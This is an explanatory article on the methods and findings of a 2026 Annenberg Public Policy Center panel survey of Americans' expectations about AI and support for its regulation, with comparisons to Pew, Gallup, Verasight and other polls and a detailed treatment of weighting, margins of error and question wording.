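# The 2026 Annenberg survey on artificial intelligence and Americans' wish for more regulation

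## The survey and how to read its numbers

In a national survey conducted in February and March 2026, 42 percent of adult U.S. citizens expected artificial intelligence (AI) to have a bad effect on the United States over the next ten years, and 17 percent expected a good one. Sixty-five percent said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI.

The survey comes from the Annenberg Public Policy Center (APPC), a research center at the University of Pennsylvania founded in 1993 that works on public understanding of politics, science and health. Its Institutions of Democracy division, which studies public opinion and political behavior, hired the independent research company SSRS to interview 1,330 people, most of them online and a few by telephone. APPC announced the results in a press release, *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026). It also published a topline, *Artificial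 Intelligence* (2026), which gives each question's wording and the percentage of people who chose each answer.

SSRS interviewed 659 people between February 17 and March 1 and another 671 between March 9 and March 20. The topline is dated May 7, and the press release came out the same month. Even the most recent answers were therefore almost seven weeks old when they became public, and events in April or May could not have influenced them.

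The November 2026 midterm elections, which would decide control of Congress and statehouses, were then six months away. *The government hasn't done enough to regulate AI, most Americans say*, in the Philadelphia Inquirer, described protests against new data centers, the large computing sites that run AI, by people who feared higher energy costs. President Trump had at first favored light regulation to beat China, but was reportedly considering government oversight of new AI models. Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, had courted data center investment and was now calling on developers to supply their own energy or pay for new generation. The federal push to build quickly also met local resistance. *Majority of Americans oppose AI data centers being built in their areas*, in the Washington Examiner (2026), reported a Gallup poll from early March in which most people did not want a data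 center nearby.

### How SSRS built the panel

The 1,330 people belong to a panel, a group that researchers recruit once and interview repeatedly. Each round of interviews is called a wave. *Institutions of Democracy National Panel Methods Report* (Su, Boote and Olzinski, 2024) describes how SSRS assembled the panel.

SSRS began with a random sample of household addresses. It sorted them by region and by what statistical models predicted about the residents, such as "likely Spanish speaking" or "likely conservative Republican." This let it put extra effort into reaching groups that surveys tend to underrepresent: people who had not finished high school, Hispanic and Black adults, Spanish speakers, adults under 25, and Republicans, particularly Trump supporters. People at the sampled addresses filled in a registration survey, and SSRS then asked them to join the panel. It recruited about 19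 percent more members than it needed, then selected from among them, keeping nearly everyone from the harder-to-reach groups.

For the first wave, in May 2024, SSRS invited 2,678 panel members, and 1,620 completed the interview. According to APPC's *Constitution Day Survey 2024* (2024), 1,541 of them answered online and 79 by telephone. SSRS paid everyone who finished, and more to those with a high school education or less. Members who did not complete the first wave lost their place on the panel, except for new recruits without a high school diploma.

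The survey's completion rate was 60 percent (1,620 divided by 2,678), but this leaves out everyone who ignored the first letter or declined to join the panel. Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* (2026) gives the rate at each stage for a similar panel. In August 2026, 92 percent of the members Pew invited to a survey took part. Of the people Pew originally approached, 12 percent had answered the recruitment survey. Of those it then invited to join, 74 percent agreed, and 40 percent of those who joined were still active. Multiplying these four rates gives a cumulative response rate of 3 percent. SSRS (2026) reports 2 percent for another of its panels, which APPC used for a different survey in July. Su and colleagues give no cumulative rate for the Institutions of Democracy panel, but there is little reason to expect a much higher one.

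A rate that low does not make a survey wrong. It does mean that a good deal depends on weighting, the step in which analysts count some people's answers more heavily so that the sample resembles the population. SSRS did this in stages:

1. It gave each person a starting weight equal to the number of addresses in that person's category divided by the number drawn from it.
2. It raised the weights of people who resembled those who had not registered, not joined or not completed the first wave.
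3. It adjusted all the weights together until the sample came close to known figures for adult citizens on sex, age, education, race, region, population density, household size, home ownership, civic engagement and voter registration.
4. It trimmed the largest and smallest weights, so that no single person counted for too much.

The effect of weighting is easiest to see with education, where it corrected most but not all of the imbalance. College graduates made up 52 percent of the people who completed the first wave but only 36 percent of adult citizens, and weighting reduced their share to 38 percent. People with a high school education or less were 20 percent of the sample and 36 percent of the population, and weighting raised their share to 33 percent.

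SSRS also weighted the panel by whom people remembered choosing in the 2020 presidential election, if they had voted. It matched these recalled votes to the certified results within five groups of counties. This guards against a sample with too many supporters of one candidate, which demographic weighting alone can miss. But it relies on memory, and the polling firm YouGov has found that while people usually report a past vote consistently, their answers become less stable after about three years. By May 2024, three and a half years had passed since the 2020 election.

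### The margin of error

For the sample as a whole, APPC puts the margin of error at 3.5 percentage points in either direction. If SSRS drew 100 samples by the same method, about 95 of them would land within that distance of the true figure. The formula is:

margin of error = 1.96 × √(design effect × p(1 − p) / n)

Here *n* is the number of people interviewed and *p* is the fraction of them who gave a particular answer. The number 1.96 comes from the bell curve, in which 95 percent of results fall within 1.96 standard errors of the middle.

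The design effect is the factor by which weighting increases the survey's sampling variance. SSRS computes it as the number of respondents times the sum of their squared weights, divided by the square of their summed weights. It is 1 when everyone has the same weight and rises as the weights become more unequal. If half the respondents have a weight of 1 and the other half a weight of 3, the design effect is 1.25, and 1,000 interviews carry as much information as 800 equally weighted ones.

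For this survey the design effect was 1.68. Pollsters usually quote the margin for a share of 50 percent, where p(1 − p) is largest. The numerator is then 1.68 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.42. Dividing by 1,330 gives 0.000316, and the square root of that is about 0.0178. Multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.0348, or 3.5 points. Without the design effect, the margin would be 2.7 points. The 1,330 interviews are about as precise as 790 from a simple random sample. The SSRS survey of July 2026 had only 1,031 respondents, but its margin was slightly smaller, at 3.4 points, because its design effect was 1.23.

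The margin of error is smaller for percentages further from 50. For the 17 percent who expected good effects, it is about 2.6 points, so the true figure probably lies between 14 and 20 percent. For the 65 percent who wanted more regulation, it is about 3.3 points. Sampling error could not plausibly change the findings that few Americans expected good effects and most wanted more regulation.

Smaller groups have wider margins of error. The margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of people, so a group a quarter the size of the sample has a margin twice as wide. The table shows the margins from this formula for several groups in the spring topline, assuming that the design effect of 1.68 holds within each group.

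| Group | People interviewed | Approximate margin at 50 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Full sample | 1,330 | ±3.5 points |
| Democrats | 646 | ±5.0 points |
| Republicans | 519 | ±5.6 points |
| Independents | 115 | ±11.8 points |
| People expecting a "very positive" effect | 84 | ±13.9 points |

Comparing two groups adds more uncertainty, because both figures could be off. The margin of error for a difference between separate groups is the square root of the sum of their squared margins. For Democrats and Republicans, that is about 7.5 points, so a smaller gap between them could be due to chance in who was sampled.

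There are so few independents partly because of how APPC counts them. Many Americans who call themselves independent will, when pressed, admit to preferring one party. Pollsters call them leaners, and APPC counts them with the party they lean toward, using answers from an earlier survey. The choice matters a great deal. In a national poll that Marquette Law School conducted on an SSRS panel, 36 percent of respondents were independents at first, and 14 percent once leaners had moved to their parties. The "independents" in APPC's tables are therefore the minority who lean neither way. (APPC later sorted the spring respondents by party a second time, with somewhat different group sizes.)

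One-point discrepancies between APPC's figures are usually due to rounding. In the spring topline, for example, 7 percent expected a "very positive" effect and 11 percent a "somewhat positive" one, but the combined figure is 17 percent, not 18, because APPC adds the unrounded percentages and rounds only the total.

### Interviewing the same people twice

SSRS surveyed the panel again between June 16 and July 19, 2026. APPC published the results of this summer wave in August in a press release, *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026), and a new topline, also titled *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The summer sample of 1,320 people included 1,241 from the spring wave, or 93 percent of the spring sample. APPC repeated five of its spring questions about AI and added new ones.

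Most polls that track opinion interview a fresh sample each time. Two such samples can show that a percentage rose or fell, but not who changed. *Longitudinal Surveys* (Hillygus and Snell, 2015) gives an example from election campaigns. Separate polls typically find about 5 percent of voters undecided at any moment, but panels, which reinterview the same people, have shown that these are not always the same voters. Similarly, if 42 percent were pessimistic about AI in two separate samples, perhaps nobody had changed their mind, or perhaps many pessimists had become hopeful while as many others had become pessimistic.

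Surveying the same people again also makes change easier to detect. Two separate samples may differ partly by chance, because one may include more pessimists. A panel largely removes this source of error by comparing each person's answers over time. The share expecting a negative effect on the country went from 41.9 percent in spring to 39.5 percent in summer. Treating the waves as separate samples, APPC estimates a change of −2.4 points, with a 95 percent range from −7.2 to +2.4. Using only the 1,241 people who answered twice, it estimates a change of −1.4 points, with a range from −5.1 to +2.3. The second range is about a quarter narrower, but both include zero, so neither method detects a real shift.

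APPC has only partly used this advantage. Its summer tables give the average change on several questions and, for some, the correlation between each person's two answers. They omit the number of people whose answers moved in each direction, which is the simplest thing a panel can provide.

### What the sample leaves out

In the survey's headlines, "Americans" means citizens aged 18 or over who do not live in institutions such as prisons and nursing homes. This excludes immigrants without citizenship, though AI and its regulation affect them too. Many national polls, including Pew's, cover all adults, which alone may explain a small difference between their results and APPC's. The panel may also lack the youngest adults, who hold some of the more distinctive opinions about AI. It was recruited for a first wave in May 2024, so unless SSRS has added members, it includes nobody who turned 18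 after that spring.

The panel's members are also practiced at answering surveys. APPC labels the spring 2026 wave "W37," but the panel has had fewer than 37 waves because the numbering did not start at one. The March 2025 wave is number 34 in SSRS's *Most Americans Support Checks on Presidential Power* (2025) but the ninth in APPC's *Constitution Day Survey 2025* (2025), which makes the spring 2026 wave the twelfth. A member who had never missed a wave had already completed eleven interviews in less than two years.

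This could distort the results in two ways. One is attrition, because the people who stay may differ from those who drop out. Thornton and Dejesus Lina (2026), in *The Politics of Survey Participation*, studied attrition in the American National Election Studies, which interview the same people before and after presidential elections. In data from 1980 to 2016, people who returned for the second interview were more interested in politics than those who dropped out, and fewer had planned not to vote (23 percent against 30 percent). But with other traits held constant, strong partisans were no more likely to return than weak ones. If attrition in APPC's panel is similar, the panel probably contains too many people who follow public affairs, but the gap between its Democrats and Republicans should be about right. The study does not cover who agrees to a first interview, the stage at which panels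 lose most people.

The other danger is panel conditioning, in which answering surveys changes what people think or how they report it. Someone SSRS asked about AI regulation in March might read up on it in April and hold a firmer opinion by July. Amaya, Hatley and Lau (2021), in *Measuring the Risks of Panel Conditioning in Survey Research*, tested for such effects in Pew's panel. They stopped asking 1,000 members about news and media for 11 months and invited 10,855 others to six more surveys on the subject. If questions about the news made people follow it, the second group should have followed it more, but 50 percent of them reported following government and current affairs "most of the time," against 57 percent of the first group. The researchers thought experienced members had most likely become more honest about their habits. The only change in behavior they found was a slight rise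 in voter registration soon after people joined the panel.

Warren and Halpern-Manners (2012), in *Panel Conditioning in Longitudinal Social Science Surveys*, argue, however, that social scientists should worry more about such effects than they do. Opinions about AI regulation are also newer than news habits and may be easier to change. The risk is small for the spring figures because APPC had not asked the panel its main AI questions before. It is greater for the summer figures, but they show no obvious sign of conditioning. The share of people who had heard at least a moderate amount about AI was 78 percent in spring and 76 percent in summer, when conditioning of this kind should have raised it.

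The documentation for 2026 is incomplete. The methods report by Su and colleagues dates from June 2024 and describes only the first wave. For 2026, the toplines give the sample sizes, dates, design effects and a short list of weighting variables that includes age, sex, race or ethnicity, education and region. The name of the weight, "weight_recall_4," suggests that SSRS still adjusts for recalled vote, but neither topline specifies whether that is the 2020 or 2024 vote. They also omit how many people SSRS invited to each wave and how closely the weighted sample matched the population.

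## What Americans expect AI to do to the country and to their own lives

In both waves SSRS asked people what they thought "the impact of artificial intelligence (AI) on the U.S. will be" over the next ten years. They could choose one of five answers, from "very positive" to "very negative," or say they were not sure. The toplines that the Annenberg Public Policy Center published in May and August give these results:

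| Expected impact on the U.S. | Spring | Summer |
|---|---|---|
| Very positive | 7% | 8% |
| Somewhat positive | 11% | 10% |
| Equally positive and negative | 32% | 35% |
| Somewhat negative | 20% | 18% |
| Very negative | 22% | 21% |
| Not sure | 9% | 8% |

The two positive answers add up to 17 percent in spring and 18 percent in summer, and the two negative ones to 42 and 39 percent. Pessimists outnumbered optimists by more than two to one each time but were never a majority. Even allowing for sampling error, their spring share would be at most about 45 percent. Leaving out the people who were not sure raises the pessimists' share to only 46 percent in spring and 43 percent in summer. Pessimists were a majority only among people who gave a positive or negative answer, at about seven in ten. APPC's description of Americans as "broadly pessimistic" in its May press release fairly describes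 which way opinion leans, but most Americans did not say they expected AI to harm the country.

The pessimists did hold the stronger views. Three times as many people expected a "very negative" effect in spring as a "very positive" one.

About a third of the public gave the middle answer, which is hard to interpret. Someone who expects both new cures and mass layoffs would choose it, and so might someone who thinks AI will change very little. In spring, 57 percent of the people who chose it thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, so the answer does not imply satisfaction with current policy.

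Another poll from the same weeks had almost the same result. In *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults for the Pew Research Center between February 17 and 23. They asked about AI's effect on "society" over the next 20 years, instead of on the United States over the next ten. Forty percent expected a negative effect, 16 percent a positive one and 31 percent an equal mixture, while 13 percent were not sure. The APPC result therefore does not depend on its panel or wording. The similarity also suggests that people were giving a general judgment of AI and thought little about the time span in the question.

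### Thirteen areas of life

SSRS also asked how AI would affect 13 specific areas over ten years, seven of them in spring and the other six in summer. The table ranks them by net rating, the percentage expecting a positive effect minus the percentage expecting a negative one.

| Area | Wave | Positive | Negative | Not sure | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical research and discoveries | Spring | 57% | 16% | 10% | +41 |
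| Effectiveness of government services | Spring | 24% | 31% | 17% | −7 |
| Education and skill development | Summer | 29% | 40% | 7% | −11 |
| The economy | Spring | 19% | 38% | 17% | −19 |
| The creative arts | Spring | 22% | 43% | 10% | −21 |
| Household utility costs | Spring | 14% | 38% | 26% | −24 |
| Mental health and well-being | Spring | 17% | 48% | 14% | −31 |
| Environmental protection | Summer | 15% | 48% | 15% | −33 |
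| China (relations or competition) | Spring | 5% | 43% | 30% | −38 |
| Accuracy of online news and information | Summer | 12% | 51% | 9% | −39 |
| Employment and jobs | Summer | 12% | 58% | 7% | −46 |
| Children's safety online | Summer | 11% | 61% | 12% | −50 |
| Personal privacy and data security | Summer | 6% | 69% | 8% | −63 |

APPC warns against reading this as a ranking from a single survey. Opinion of AI in general hardly changed between the waves, so combining them probably distorts the order little. Sampling error matters more. The margin of error on these net ratings is 4 or 5 points, and a gap of less than about 6 points between areas from different waves means very little. Sampling error could easily reverse the order of China and online news, but not that of medical research and privacy.

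Twelve of the 13 areas have negative net ratings, but more than half of respondents expected harm in only four, and in one of those, online news, the majority was within the margin of error. The number of negative ratings also depends on which areas APPC chose to ask about. Privacy and children's safety online worried people long before chatbots. A list that included translation, road safety and help for disabled people might have drawn more positive ratings.

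APPC said in its August press release that the areas closest to people's own lives had the worst ratings. That is true of privacy, children's safety and jobs, but household utility costs rank in the middle of the table even though they affect everyone who pays an electricity bill, and China ranks near the bottom despite being remote from most people's lives. The questions were also about each area in general, so respondents did not say whether AI would compromise their own data or endanger their own children.

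Net ratings don't show how many people had no opinion. Thirty percent were not sure what effect AI would have on the China item and 26 percent were not sure about utility costs, three times as many as on the national question. Among those with an opinion, 61 percent expected a bad effect on China, about the same as the 62 percent for jobs, although the two net ratings are 8 points apart. The figure for utility costs is 51 percent.

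Inexperience with AI accounts for some of this uncertainty. Among people who had not used AI in the past month, 40 percent were unsure about China and 40 percent about utility costs. But 27 percent of the most frequent users were also unsure about China, and daily chatbot use teaches people little about diplomacy. The utility question was also ambiguous, because a "positive" impact on costs presumably means lower bills, but a hurried respondent could take it to mean higher ones.

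### One question about China, two names

The China item is "Relations between the United States and China" in the May topline and "U.S. competition with China" in the August one. SSRS asked it only in spring, and the percentages in both match, so APPC changed the label after people had answered.

Respondents more likely saw the May version. The August topline also shortens several other items. It changes "Movies, music, and other creative arts" to "The creative arts" and omits a parenthesis explaining that "Household utility costs" meant bills such as electricity or water.

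The 43 percent's answer is best read as a forecast of more hostility between the two countries, whereas expecting a negative effect on U.S. competition with China would suggest that the United States would fall behind. Someone who expects AI to give America a decisive lead might expect relations to get worse for that very reason, so the answers are poor evidence that Americans expect to lose a technological race.

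### People's own lives and jobs

Pew, unlike APPC, asked about AI's overall effect on people's own lives, with the same answer choices and 20-year period as in its question about society. Gottfried and colleagues found that 31 percent expected a negative effect on themselves, 23 percent a positive one and 27 percent an equal mixture, while 19 percent were not sure. The net rating was −8, compared with −24 for society, so people were less pessimistic about themselves than about society. They were also less certain about the effect on themselves.

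Among people with upper incomes, 34 percent expected AI to be good for them and 24 percent expected it to be bad. Among people with lower incomes, 17 percent expected good and 32 percent bad. Men were about evenly divided, while 33 percent of women expected AI to be bad for them and 17 percent expected it to be good. Asian adults, whom Pew interviewed only in English, were the most optimistic about their own lives, with 41 percent expecting good and 20 percent bad. They were also the only one of these groups to expect more good than harm for society, by 30 percent to 24.

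APPC came closest to a personal question in spring, when SSRS asked people how worried they were about losing their job or having their hours cut because of AI. Ten percent were very worried and 18 percent somewhat worried (29 percent combined, because of rounding). Forty-one percent were not too worried or not at all worried, and 30 percent said they were not working.

APPC's press release says 41 percent of employed people were worried. Both figures are correct, but the 29 percent is a share of all respondents, including retirees and others without jobs. Since 70 percent of respondents were working, the share of workers who were worried is 29 divided by 70, or 41 percent. This is easy to misread because 41 percent is also, by coincidence, the share of all respondents who were not worried. The employed-only figure is the better measure of anxiety among workers, while the 29 percent better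 shows how widespread the worry is among the public.

The choice matters most when comparing age groups. The last column here divides the worried by those who were working, using the rounded figures in the August topline:

| Age | Worried, as a share of all | Not working | Worried, as a share of those working |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 29% | 13% | 33% |
| 30–49 | 44% | 8% | 48% |
| 50–64 | 28% | 30% | 40% |
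| 65 and over | 8% | 73% | about 30% |

Workers aged 65 and over were about as worried as workers under 30, although the sample included so few of them that their figure could be off by about 13 points. People 65 and over seem almost unworried when the figure also includes those who don't work. Workers aged 30 to 49 were the most worried, and chance alone would be unlikely to produce a gap as large as the one between them and workers under 30.

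The question combines losing a job with losing hours, so some people who said they were worried may have feared only fewer hours. It also leaves out anyone already out of work, including people who might have blamed AI for their unemployment.

Far more people expected AI to damage employment in general than worried about their own jobs. In summer, 58 percent expected a bad effect on "employment and jobs." Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* summarized a Bentley University and Gallup poll in which nearly eight in ten thought AI would reduce the number of U.S. jobs over the next decade and 6 percent thought it would increase it. A person can expect job losses without worrying about them, so these questions measure different things, but the answers fit Pew's finding that people expect AI to be worse for society than for themselves.

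### Younger people are the most pessimistic

Adults under 30 were the most pessimistic about the country in both waves. In spring, 53 percent of them expected a negative effect and 9 percent a positive one, compared with 32 and 21 percent of people 65 and over. In summer, the figures were 47 and 11 percent for the youngest group and 30 and 21 percent for the oldest. Each wave had just over 200 people under 30, which puts the margin of error at 8 or 9 points, so the spring majority is uncertain and the apparent improvement by summer could be chance. The gap between young and old is clear, and Pew also found it, with 48 percent of adults under 30 expecting harm to society compared with 35 percent of those 65 and over.

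The age gap varied by subject. It was widest on the environment, where 67 percent of the youngest group and 35 percent of the oldest expected harm, and on utility costs, at 53 and 25 percent. It was small on privacy, at 72 and 64 percent. The oldest group expected less harm partly because more of them were unsure. On the environment, 23 percent of them were not sure, compared with 5 percent of the youngest. But even among people with an opinion, the young were much more negative.

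Unfamiliarity with AI cannot explain young adults' pessimism. In the summer, 89 percent of them had heard at least a moderate amount about AI, compared with 69 percent of the oldest group. Gottfried and colleagues found that 66 percent of adults under 30 used chatbots, compared with 23 percent of those 65 and over. Concern about their current jobs does not explain the pessimism well either, since young workers were less worried than those in their thirties and forties.

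### People who use AI expect less harm

Among the public as a whole, however, people who use AI are less negative about it than people who do not. SSRS asked respondents how often they had used or interacted with AI in the past month, and APPC sorted them into three groups: non-users (never), light users ("once or twice" or "a few times"), and heavy users ("many times" or "almost every day").

| Group | Negative, spring | Positive, spring | Negative, summer | Positive, summer |
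|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-users | 46% | 11% | 54% | 9% |
| Light users | 47% | 15% | 40% | 14% |
| Heavy users | 34% | 23% | 29% | 29% |

In summer, the share expecting AI to harm the country fell steadily from non-users to heavy users. In spring, light users were as negative as non-users, but heavy users were less negative. Only the difference between heavy users and everyone else appeared in both waves.

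The people who use AI most were more optimistic than others about what it will do for the country, but as a group they were evenly divided in summer and leaned toward pessimism in spring. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist at APPC, called them "the most optimistic" but added that their optimism disappears on concrete matters. The topline supports this for privacy and jobs. In each of the three usage groups, 68 to 69 percent expected harm to privacy and 57 to 59 percent expected harm to jobs. But 72 percent of heavy users expected good effects on medical research, compared with 31 percent of non-users.

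APPC then checked whether differences between heavy users and other people, such as income or education, might explain the link between use and outlook. It reports that the gap remained after a statistical model accounted for party, age, gender, education, income, race and religion. It did not publish the size of the remaining gap.

People who use AI more have also heard more about it. In spring, 95 percent of heavy users had heard at least a moderate amount about AI, compared with 46 percent of non-users. When APPC analyzed use and awareness together, use predicted a less negative view, but the amount people had heard did not. Pew's figures also show little difference by awareness, with 39 percent of people who had heard a lot about AI and 41 percent of those who had heard a little expecting it to harm society.

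### Why this does not show that use makes people optimistic

The figures would look the same whether using AI improves people's opinion of it or people who already dislike AI stay away from it. There is good evidence that many do stay away. When Gottfried and colleagues asked people who did not use chatbots why, six in ten named lack of interest as a major reason, followed by concerns about privacy and accuracy. Fewer than a third said a major reason was that they did not know how. About seven in ten thought they were unlikely to start within a year. Many of these people probably had a low opinion of AI to begin with.

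Traits missing from APPC's list of controls, such as occupation, trust in technology companies or a general liking for gadgets, could make people both more likely to use AI and more optimistic about it. A programmer whose employer pays for AI tools may use them daily and also have good reasons to expect AI to be beneficial. Adjusting for income and education would not fully remove the influence of occupation.

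Earlier data also cannot show whether using AI makes people optimistic or optimism leads people to use AI. *Who Bears the Risk When Generative AI Enters Transport* (2026) includes an analysis of U.S. adults surveyed in August 2024. After controlling for age, gender, race, education, income, region, type of area and political ideology, it found that generative AI users had about 42 percent lower odds than non-users of reporting a more negative outlook (coefficient −0.539). The paper cautions that a survey taken at one moment cannot separate the two explanations.

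Using AI can also lower people's opinion of it. *Persona Migration and Expectation Recalibration in Generative AI Adoption* (2026) followed employees of a state transportation department through an eight-week trial of Microsoft's Copilot assistant for office work. Their rating of its usefulness fell significantly after they used it, while their trust in it and their intention to use it hardly changed. Although the study covered one workplace and asked about Copilot rather than the country's future, it observed people both before and after they gained experience.

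Young people use AI more than older people do, but they also expect more harm from it. This is compatible with APPC's finding, because users within each age group could still be less negative than nonusers. But wider use does not necessarily make the public more optimistic. According to Pew, the share of adults who use chatbots rose from 33 percent in 2024 to 49 percent in early 2026, when the public was still predominantly negative about AI.

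APPC interviewed 1,241 people twice, so it could check whether those who took up AI between the waves became more hopeful, and whether those who were already hopeful in spring were more likely to take it up. It has published a similar analysis for data centers, which found that AI use in spring did not predict later opposition to them, but it has not published one for the national question. An experiment that gave AI tools to randomly chosen people and compared their views with everyone else's some months later would give stronger evidence.

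### An unexplained fall in reported use

Between the two waves, the share of people who had used AI at least a few times in the past month fell from 67 to 59 percent. Daily or near-daily use fell from 22 to 16 percent, and the share who had not used AI at all rose from 16 to 21 percent. The 8-point drop is too large to be explained by sampling error, which could account for about 5 points even if the waves had interviewed entirely different people. The waves interviewed mostly the same people, so a change in who took part is also an unlikely cause.

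APPC has offered no explanation. Its August press release reports the 59 percent figure without mentioning the earlier one and describes AI use as still widespread. The topline's table of changes between the waves also omits AI use.

Other polls from 2026 show use rising or holding steady:

- Edison Research at SSRS's *Weekly AI Usage Up 36 Million Americans in Three Months* (2026) put weekly chatbot use at 52 percent of adults in February and 65 percent in May. This tracker belongs to the same company that conducts APPC's interviews, though it uses a different panel.
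- Edelman (2026), in *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled*, reported that the share using AI at least six days a week went from 8 percent in March to 19 percent in August. The figures come from polls by the research group Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos.
- Ipsos' *Generative AI use is getting more mainstream in America* (2026) found no change since November 2025 in the share of people familiar with AI tools who used them often or sometimes. But those using them "often" had increased from 17 to 24 percent, and those never using them had dropped from 26 to 17 percent.

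The reported drop in Americans' AI use in the summer therefore probably reflects a change in how APPC's respondents answered, not a real decline. Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026) notes that new wording can alter how people report their use, but APPC's toplines give the same wording for both waves. The school holidays might have reduced use among students, and the share of people under 30 who had used AI at least a few times did fall by 10 points, but it fell just as much among people aged 50 to 64.

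People may have interpreted the question differently over time. "Use or interact with" AI can cover a long conversation with a chatbot or a glance at the summary above a page of search results, and as such features become ordinary, people may stop thinking of them as AI. Having been interviewed before, people may also have reported their use more honestly the second time, as Amaya and colleagues thought experienced members of Pew's panel did with their news habits. Nobody has tested either idea on APPC's data.

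The fall also complicates the comparison of users with non-users, because some people changed groups. If light users with a poor opinion of AI gave it up during the spring, or stopped counting what they did as use, their move would make the remaining light users look less negative and the non-users more negative. Both groups did shift in those directions, with negative views falling from 47 to 40 percent among light users and rising from 46 to 54 percent among non-users, though each change is small enough to be chance.

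## How pessimism differs from concern, anxiety and dislike

The Brighter Side of News' *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI* described the public in the spring wave as "far more uneasy than excited" about what AI could mean for the country. SSRS asked people what impact they expected, not whether they felt uneasy or excited, and the only worry it asked about was losing a job or working hours. One wave also cannot show that concern is increasing, and the Annenberg Public Policy Center found the pessimistic share statistically unchanged in summer. The title of ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse* has two more errors, since 42 percent is not most Americans and the question was about the country rather than their own lives.

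The difference between these words matters when comparing polls. Polls from 2026 put the share of Americans who are excited about AI at 9, 16 or 48 percent, and the balance of opinion ranges from almost six to one against AI to an even split. Much of this variation exists because pollsters are measuring different things.

### Forecasts, feelings and opinions

APPC asked respondents for a forecast of what will happen to the country, and 42 percent gave a negative answer while 17 percent gave a positive one. A forecast need not involve any feeling. A retired person, for example, may calmly expect AI to put many other people out of work.

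People can also be concerned about outcomes they think unlikely. In September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73 percent of Americans were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. But when The Economist/YouGov (2026) polled 1,604 adult citizens between May 29 and June 1, only 22 percent agreed that everyone on earth would die if anybody built an artificial superintelligence, while 50 percent disagreed. The questions differ, but many people evidently worry about a catastrophe they do not expect.

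The best-known measure of concern is a balance of feelings, in which people say which of two feelings is stronger. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) gives the results for 3,488 adults interviewed between June 22 and 28, with a margin of error of 1.8 points. Pew asked whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally concerned and excited. It has asked this since 2021:

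| Date | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* shows that Americans have grown more concerned about AI over five years, but almost all of the increase came between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, soon after the release of ChatGPT. The figure has since stayed between 50 and 52 percent. Pew changed the question after 2021, when it referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs" and explained what they do. But the 2021 and 2022 results are nearly the same, so the new wording probably did not cause the later jump.

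Gallup (2026) asked a different question and found a more recent increase. The share of respondents who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31 percent in 2025 to 39 percent in 2026, close to the 40 percent recorded in 2023. Neither series was more negative in 2026 than in 2023.

Asking about the balance of people's feelings doesn't measure how strong those feelings are. Someone who is slightly concerned and not at all excited gives the same answer as someone who is terrified. The middle answer, "equally", is as ambiguous as APPC's, because people with no feelings about AI may choose it too.

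Pollsters can avoid this by asking about each feeling separately. Verasight, a polling company, surveyed 1,690 adults on June 18 and 19 for *AI leaves more Americans anxious than excited* (2026), with a margin of error of 2.8 points. Sixty-one percent agreed that "I feel anxious about the rise of AI," and 48 percent that "I'm excited about the possibilities AI brings to my life."

Finally, some pollsters ask whether people have a favorable or unfavorable opinion of AI, as they would about a politician. Of the four kinds of question, this comes closest to measuring like or dislike. In Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026), a survey conducted October 1 to 5, 46 percent had a favorable opinion and 45 percent an unfavorable one. Thirty-five percent of those with an unfavorable opinion still said they used AI every week. Navigator interviews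 about 1,000 registered voters in each wave, according to its *Healthcare and MAHA* (2026).

### Why 9 percent and 48 percent can both be excited

Verasight's two figures add up to more than 100 percent, so at least 8 or 9 percent of people must have been both anxious and excited. The overlap could be as high as 48 percent, if everyone who was excited was also anxious. People who felt both are counted in both figures, so whatever the size of the overlap, people who were only anxious outnumbered people who were only excited by 13 points.

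In Pew's poll, 9 percent were more excited than concerned about AI, 43 points fewer than were more concerned than excited. Another 37 percent felt both equally, so 46 percent were at least as excited as concerned, close to Verasight's 48 percent. The similarity may be partly coincidence, since Verasight's statement about excitement was also more personal than its statement about anxiety. But the two polls are compatible, and someone who read only Pew's 9 percent would badly underestimate how many Americans look forward to something about AI.

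A checklist gives a number in between. YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adult citizens between March 31 and April 2 to select every word that described how they felt about advances in AI. Fifty-four percent chose "cautious," 47 percent "concerned," 23 percent "hopeful," 23 percent "scared" and 16 percent "excited." Many people probably stopped after the few words that fit best. With an agree-or-disagree statement, they have to consider excitement directly, and mild excitement is enough for a "somewhat agree." Those answers make up 35 of Verasight's 48 points.

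People also agree more easily with a statement when nobody offers the opposite view. In the Economist/YouGov poll of late May, 65 percent agreed that AI would open up ways of doing things that people cannot yet imagine, and 54 percent agreed that it would change jobs as earlier tools had, letting people do more. Yet only 17 percent of the same sample expected AI's effects on the U.S. economy to be mainly positive. In Navigator's October survey, 68 percent found it appealing that AI could make information quicker to find, while 75 percent were concerned about bad actors using it for things like cyberattacks. Respondents did not agree with everything, however. In Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), about six in ten rejected the statement that AI was having a positive impact on society overall.

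### What a middle answer does

Verasight offered no neutral answer in June 2026, but its *Four in ten feel excited about AI's possibilities*, from July and August 2025, did. In 2025, 40 percent agreed with the same statement about excitement, 30 percent disagreed and 30 percent were neutral. In 2026, without the neutral option, agreement was 8 points higher and disagreement 22 points higher. Most people who might have chosen the neutral answer therefore seem to have leaned against AI when they had to choose.

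Some of the difference may be a real change over those ten months. A neutral option should mostly attract people with weak opinions, but "strongly disagree" also rose, from 16 to 23 percent. An experiment that randomly gave half of one sample the neutral option would separate the two effects.

The wording of a poll's middle answer may matter even more than whether the poll offers one. The table compares four polls from early 2026 that asked about AI's effect on society or the country. The third is an Economist/YouGov poll of March 6 to 9 (YouGov, 2026).

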